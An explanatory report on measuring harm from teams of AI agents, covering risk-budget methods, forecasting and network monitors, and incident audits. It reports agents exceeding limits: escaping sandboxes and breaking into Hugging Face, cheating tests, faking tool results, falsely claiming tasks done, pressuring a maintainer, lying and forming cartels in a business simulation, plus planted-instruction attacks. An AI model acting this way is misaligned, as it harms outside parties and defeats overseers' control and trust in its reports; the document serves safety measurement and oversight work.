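The middle row shows how far a method can miss its target when new tasks no longer resemble the old ones. The full version of the method gives more weight to similar past runs and is more cautious when there are few of them. When tasks change in this way, its guarantee is only approximate and depends on how well it measures similarity.

The paper defines the 5.5% risk as a share of all runs, including those the agent handed over. The full method accepted 136 of every 1,000 tasks, and 55 of those were faulty, so someone who relied on an accepted answer faced a risk of about 40%.

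ToolChain-CRC also counts a rejected run as harmless. That makes sense if the run only produced an answer that nobody has seen, but not if it has already made a payment. ToolChain-CRC has a separate alarm that can interrupt a run, but CARB's approach of checking each action before it happens suits refunds better.

### Forecasting a violation

Some systems try to predict harm several steps ahead, but without a guarantee. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAST, which monitors conversations between a user and a model. After each turn, it estimates how likely the first safety violation is to come in one, two or three turns, or later. It warns if the total probability for the next three turns exceeds a threshold.

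RECAST warned of 88.3% of violations, an average of 2.41 turns in advance, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. It caught 94.3% of privacy violations with a false alarm rate of 24.6%, and 77.1% of chemical and biological harm violations with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the false alarm rate from 18.6% to 9.8%, but also cut the average warning time from 3.32 turns to 2.07.

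Half the training conversations were harmful, but very few would be in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and RECAST gave a false alarm in 12.3% of harmless ones, fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. Using the warnings to block attacks reduced the attackers' success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. The rate was about the same (45.7%) with an existing defence that checks the conversation so far.

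There may be few early signs that a run will fail. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that only a small fraction of turns were highly relevant to the final failure, and that these tended to come late. *PrefixGuard* (2026) found that looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but did not always catch more failures.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, set a more modest goal for teams of agents. Their auditor tries to detect a decisive error as soon as an agent makes it. A decisive error is the earliest step at which a correction could have turned the failure into a success. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task located such errors more accurately than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the refund team, the auditor might catch a misread receipt before the checker saw the summary.

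### The shape of the message network

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, look for warning signs in who talks to whom. They use Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the contacts of two linked agents. For agents i and j, it is

κ = 1 − W/d,

where d is the number of links between them and W is the average distance needed to move i's pattern of contacts onto j's.

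Suppose the intake agent and the checker message each other and two other agents each, all equally often. If both message the same two agents, only a third of the pattern has to move, by one link, so W is 1/3 and the curvature is 2/3. If they share no contacts and their link is the only connection between the two sides of the team, W is 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3. Positive curvature indicates overlapping contacts, which might form an echo chamber. Negative curvature indicates a bottleneck, where one agent's mistake could affect everything that passes through.

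The system learns from normal runs how messages and curvature usually change together, and gives a warning when a run departs from that pattern. The researchers tested it on simulated teams of 12 to 15 agents, using about 2,000 normal runs and 2,000 risky ones.

| Method | AUROC, attacks | AUROC, other failures | Notice before an attack became visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message content only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 rounds |
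| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 rounds |
| Both together | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 rounds |

Curvature alone gave false alarms in 32% of cases where healthy teams worked closely together, compared with 7% for the combined method. The paper also reports 3.4 rounds' warning of failures without an attacker. That figure is hard to interpret because warning time is measured relative to the first explicit violation in the messages, and the paper says these runs had none.

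Forecasts and curvature could still help enforce a budget. Conformal risk control works with any risk score fixed in advance, so a gate could use either as its score. A better score would let the gate allow more harmless work under the same budget.

### Sharing a budget among many agents

Suppose the retailer runs twenty agents and gives each a budget of 1%. The chance that at least one causes harm could be as high as 20%, depending on how their failures are related.

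The retailer could guarantee a total of at most 5%, however the failures are related, by giving each of the twenty agents a budget of 0.25%. Because a budget can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), each type of agent would then need at least 399 logged episodes. The retailer could instead treat one joint run of all twenty agents as a single episode and set a common threshold. This needs at least 19 joint runs, but with only 19, the threshold could not allow harm in any of them. Joint calibration also avoids leaving most of the budget unused when the agents tend to fail together.

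Either way, the retailer should log the agents while they work as a team. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) calibrated models working alone so that their sets of possible answers included the right one 90% of the time. This fell to 74% when the models saw other agents all giving the same wrong answer.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, tested a divided budget on a sequence of three models, each of which either answers a question or passes it on. If a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets two wrong, it adds 2 percentage points to the system's overall error rate, even though its own error rate is 20%. Only one model answers each question, so these contributions add up exactly to the overall rate, and the researchers can give each model a share of the total budget. In a refund team, several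 agents could harm the same customer, so the sum would be only an upper limit.

All three models stayed within their shares on all three sets of questions, but the total budget was 45%, which is far too loose for payments. The method counts only wrong answers that a model accepted. If every model passes a question on, the system returns its most confident answer, and an error in that answer doesn't count towards the budget.

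*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports the closest test of a limit on harm across many agents. It simulated purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. A sudden price rise led all the agents to try to buy at once. The table shows the average loss as a multiple of the company's limit.

| Number of agents | Separate limits for each agent | Shared budget |
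|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

Before each order, the system sets aside 52% of the order's value from the shared budget, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, and the system blocks any order that would exceed what is left. Orders lost only 25% of their value on average, so losses were about half the limit when the whole budget was in use. With 50 agents, only 14% of the purchases proposed during the price rise were allowed, and once the budget had run out, ordinary purchases had to wait too. Stopping all the agents after losses reached the limit worked less well, with average losses of 2.2 times the limit when losses were reported late.

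The shared budget failed when the price rise also made orders harder to reverse. When the company could recover an average of only 25% of an order's value, down from 75%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, even though the system's records showed it was within budget. A shared cause like this could plausibly affect real agents. In AgentDojo logs, agents that read the same planted instruction while doing different tasks took the same external action in 84% of runs on average.

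The purchasing agents followed simple rules and did not use language models. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes limits across a whole company's agents, but says that its framework still needs testing in real use. None of these studies calibrated a single harm budget for a team of language-model agents using tools. To do so, researchers could log runs of a whole team, set one threshold using half of the runs and measure harm in the other half. They would need to include runs in which one forged receipt or faulty price list reaches every agent.

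## What do real incidents and current reporting make measurable?

Calculating a rate of harm requires counting both the runs that went well and those that went wrong, but reports of real incidents usually cover only the failure. Two incidents from July 2026, in which agents coordinated beyond their limits, are unusually well documented, but they still supply only some of the figures needed to measure accumulated risk.

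### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were trying to pass the test, often by cheating. They used an internal software store as a message board, found a way onto the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

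The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and found evidence linking it to Hugging Face the next day. Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents left one another notes during training, and on 27 June, when an alert led staff to an improvised message board. The responders to that alert advised that the test did not need to stop.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found about 1,200 agents on the board, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, though the share that joined depends heavily on which agents are counted.

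| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched (tens of thousands) | A few per cent at most |
| All agents that used the board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack (533) | Over 90% |

The first figure is closest to the risk of launching one more agent in the same test, while the last describes agents that had already found the board. Neither applies to ordinary products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers.

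### How much did the agents influence one another?

OpenAI names messages between agents as one of three causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. The timing supports this, because participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20% of agents on the board to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

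But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade. Nearly all of them also used the same model, and many faced the same obstacle, so they could have behaved similarly without any messages. The 90% figure is therefore not the kind of adoption rate an epidemic model needs. To estimate one, researchers could give many agents the same impossible task, let a random half read the board, and compare how many in each half broke the rules.

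Wijk and colleagues believe that the group of agents reached some milestones no single agent could have reached, but they could not determine how much of the coordination only distracted the agents. By 13 July, when the investigated period ended, the agents had not found a general way to cheat the test's scoring.

The records are also incomplete, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain tool results that agents faked. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. If someone stopped them because of their behaviour, treating the stop as an ordinary time limit would bias any estimate of the hazard.

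### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case of coordination in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%).

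In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting real-world harm.

These runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained line of activity. A standard confidence interval around 21% would be too narrow because it assumes independent runs.

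The rate also depends on the setup. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world.

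People can also use groups of agents to cause harm on purpose. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and hand them to other copies of Claude. Those agents did what their operator wanted, so a count of agents that exceeded their operators' limits would not include the campaign.

### Cases from a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a search for failures in a live laboratory. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had lasting memory, the ability to run commands, and access to email, chat and files. Some interactions were ordinary, and others were attempts to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases,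 an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

These cases show what can go wrong when agents have real tools and several people can contact them, but not how often it happens. The researchers were looking for failures and chose representative examples, so dividing eleven cases by two weeks would not give a meaningful rate. Bouke also found no usable measure of exposure in the study. A retailer could use the cases as a list of things to test, then count how often each occurs in a fixed number of refund episodes.

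### What 22 incident reports contain

Bouke audited 22 incidents documented between January 2025 and September 2026, including those at OpenAI and AISI. Only one involved a deployed agent, and the rest occurred in tests or training. The audit could include only incidents that someone had noticed and documented, so it does not show that deployed agents are safer.

| Question | Answer across the 22 incidents |
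|---|---|
| Did anything happen outside the approved limits? | Yes in 20 |
| Could the agent have completed its task within those limits? | No in 6, unknown in 9 |
| Did the agent stop or ask for help? | It continued in 13, unknown in 5 |
| Were several agents involved? | Yes in 7 |
| Did a supposedly isolated agent have a route to the internet? | Yes in 19 |

All seven incidents with several agents involved an improvised channel, such as a public wiki or a file-sharing site, that would not have appeared in a diagram of the intended topology.

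An agent sometimes fails to stop because the software prevents it. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software kept the command for doing so from working. It tried to give up seven more times. An analyst who counted only successful stops would miss these attempts and conclude that this agent never stops.

The reports don't give the number of blocked attempts, so readers cannot separate the agent's behaviour from the strength of its surroundings.

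Recent counts are probably also too low. For example, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this 54 days later and disclosed it another 44 days after that, so a count made in August would have left it out.

### A ratio of 47

OpenAI's report contains enough information for one comparison, between the tasks in its test and the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed.

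Suppose the agents discussed 100 tasks. Then 93 came from the 198 unsolved tasks, which is 47% of them. The other seven came from the 700 solved tasks, which is 1% of them. Bouke's ratio is therefore

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed on the board. This ratio doesn't depend on the total number of tasks discussed, which cancels out.

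An agent with an unsolved task may have been less than 47 times as likely to break the rules at each attempt. Agents may have worked longer on tasks they couldn't solve, which would have given them more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed. Bouke reads its chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of seven settings and about 7% at the highest. If agents made ten times as many attempts on unsolved tasks, the ratio per attempt would be much smaller than 47.

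The unsolved tasks are also not necessarily the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that no model solved, so the solved tasks may include impossible ones that a model answered by another route. The ratio is still good evidence that testers should record whether a task can be completed within the rules.

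### What 102 evaluations record

Bouke also audited 102 evaluations of agent safety, 15 of which clearly involved several agents. Most recorded when an agent broke a rule, but few recorded the other information needed to calculate how risk builds up.

| What the evaluation did | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a violation | 87 |
| Treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
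| Did both | 20 |
| Distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones | 11 fully, 12 partly |
| Distinguished running out of attempts from failure | 10 fully, 10 partly |
| Released records of every step | 20 fully, 6 partly |
| Reported everything needed to estimate cumulative risk | 0 |

Suppose testers run two payment agents on 100 difficult refunds each, with a limit of 14 attempts per refund. Each agent breaks a rule on five refunds. The first agent hands the other 95 to a person, while the second is still trying to complete them when it reaches the limit. An evaluation that records only violations gives both agents a violation rate of 5%. If the retailer raised the limit to 100 attempts, the first agent's risk would stay the same, but the second agent's would probably rise.

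The study that came closest to a full record released 840 traces, stated its attempt limits and recorded blocked actions. It did not record when agents stopped safely, so its data cannot show how often they did so instead of breaking a rule.

Many of these evaluations had other aims, such as comparing models under one fixed limit. Bouke also designed the audit around what the competing-hazards model needs. Some answers were a matter of judgement. If every partial or unclear answer counted as a yes, the number of evaluations that treated safe stopping as a separate outcome would rise only from 26 to 38, and the number that recorded both outcomes would rise from 20 to 27. Still, no evaluation would meet every condition. The figure of 87 combines harm outside the approved limits with cheating on a task, so it is not a count of dangerous actions.

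### What Bouke wants reports to include

Bouke proposes one record for every attempt. The right-hand column shows how a retailer might fill in the record after a payment agent tries an administrator's password.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run, scenario, model, agent and group | Claim 5512, closed account, payment agent, refund team |
| Whether the agent can complete the task within its limits | No |
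| Attempt limit, and whether the agent knows it | 14, not known |
| Number of this attempt | 6 |
| What happened | Blocked attempt outside the limits |
| Whether an action outside the limits took effect | No |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the system let it | Did not try |
| What any monitor did | Noticed the attempt but did not end the run |
| What followed any harm, such as detection or recovery | Not applicable |
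| Whether the run ended or reached its limit | Neither |
| Location of the original record | Link to the log |

With enough of these records, all using the same definition of an attempt, the retailer could estimate the chances of completion, safe stopping and escape at each attempt.

Developers rarely have such detailed records ready to publish after an incident, so Bouke asks for less in incident reports:

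- whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits
- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it
- what allowed the action to succeed, such as internet access or an exposed password
- how many agents took part, and how they shared information
- when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the developer disclosed it.

These fields would not be enough to measure every kind of risk in a team. The attempt record identifies the group but not who read which message, so it can't be used to trace how an error spread. The retailer would need to add that information and a field for the size of a loss.

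### Harm with no incident to count

Some harm may never appear in an incident report because no single event looks serious. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe harm that develops through repeated use, recurring decisions and feedback between systems. They argue that safety work neglects this kind of harm by focusing on catastrophes and identifiable incidents.

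Suppose the refund team asks 10% of customers for extra proof of purchase, but 12% of those writing in a second language. If 1,000 customers a week write in a second language, that is 20 more requests a week, or about 1,040 a year. Each request is within the rules. If some customers give up and the team records their claims as unfounded, its agents may ask similar customers for proof even more often, which would widen the gap.

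Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is hard to detect. No striking event draws attention to it. People and organisations also influence what happens, so they may explain the change. Testers must also choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline. An average can hide the harm as well. In the refund example, if the team handles 5,000 claims a week, it asks for extra proof on 10.4% of them overall, and that figure doesn't show that one group is treated differently.

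Checking one message at a time may not be enough. On social media, for comparison, every post a person sees could be acceptable while the overall pattern still does harm. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. Another study found that social media use was associated with better moods for some adolescents and worse moods for others.

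The evidence on AI is limited and mostly concerns people talking to a single chatbot. In one study, three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. In a separate four-week trial, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this does not show that the extra use caused them.

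The paper is a position paper with no new data, so it cannot establish how common such harm is. It suggests looking for such harm by defining the harmful outcome in advance, measuring it repeatedly, and changing one feature of the system while keeping the rest the same. The retailer could randomly assign some claims to a checker that sees only a standardised summary, then compare how often each group of customers abandons valid claims over several months. Tests with simulated customers could show whether the agents treat people differently, but not whether real people would abandon their claims.

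### When agents belong to different organisations

The retailer can collect these records for its own agents, but it may have no access to records from a bank's or a customer's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises a framework that the department commissioned from the Gradient Institute. The institute's 2025 report covered agents under one organisation's control, whereas the new framework has three tiers.

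| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Failures that become important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | The retailer's refund team | Poor coordination and spreading errors |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules | The retailer's agents and its bank's agents | Conflict or collusion between agents with different interests |
| Open environment | No central authority | The retailer's agents and a customer's personal agent | Damage to shared systems, such as markets or reputation scores |

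Each tier includes the risks of the one before it. The framework also describes controls and who could apply them. In the first tier, for example, the retailer could require agents to exchange information in fixed fields, or save its work so it can return to an earlier state after an error.

The department uses a public experiment to illustrate how an error spreads. One agent invented a list of contacts and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had once existed and tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

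In the second tier, the shared rules could require every organisation to hand over monitoring data. Without that data, the retailer might see that its own agent raised a price but not that a rival's agent had just done the same. In the third tier, even counting agents is difficult because one agent can pose as many (a Sybil attack). If a fraudster's agent poses as ten satisfied customers, their ten recommendations provide no more evidence than one.

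The framework catalogues risks and controls, so it can help the retailer decide what to measure and who must supply the data, but it does not provide the failure rates needed to set a risk budget.

### Tests in developers' system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and reports the results of its safety tests. In August 2026, Anderson found very few tests of several agents together in these cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what groups of agents could do. The only other example was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

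Even this one test revealed problems that testing a single agent could not have. Claude lied to other agents, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating the test after each change in training can therefore show whether the change made agents treat one another worse. But a contest between businesses reveals little about whether agents that should work separately would start to cooperate, as they did at OpenAI.

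Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has planned more training and testing for interactions between agents. It has also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This was a test on a known incident, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. Frequent false alarms would interrupt a lot of harmless research, because OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.
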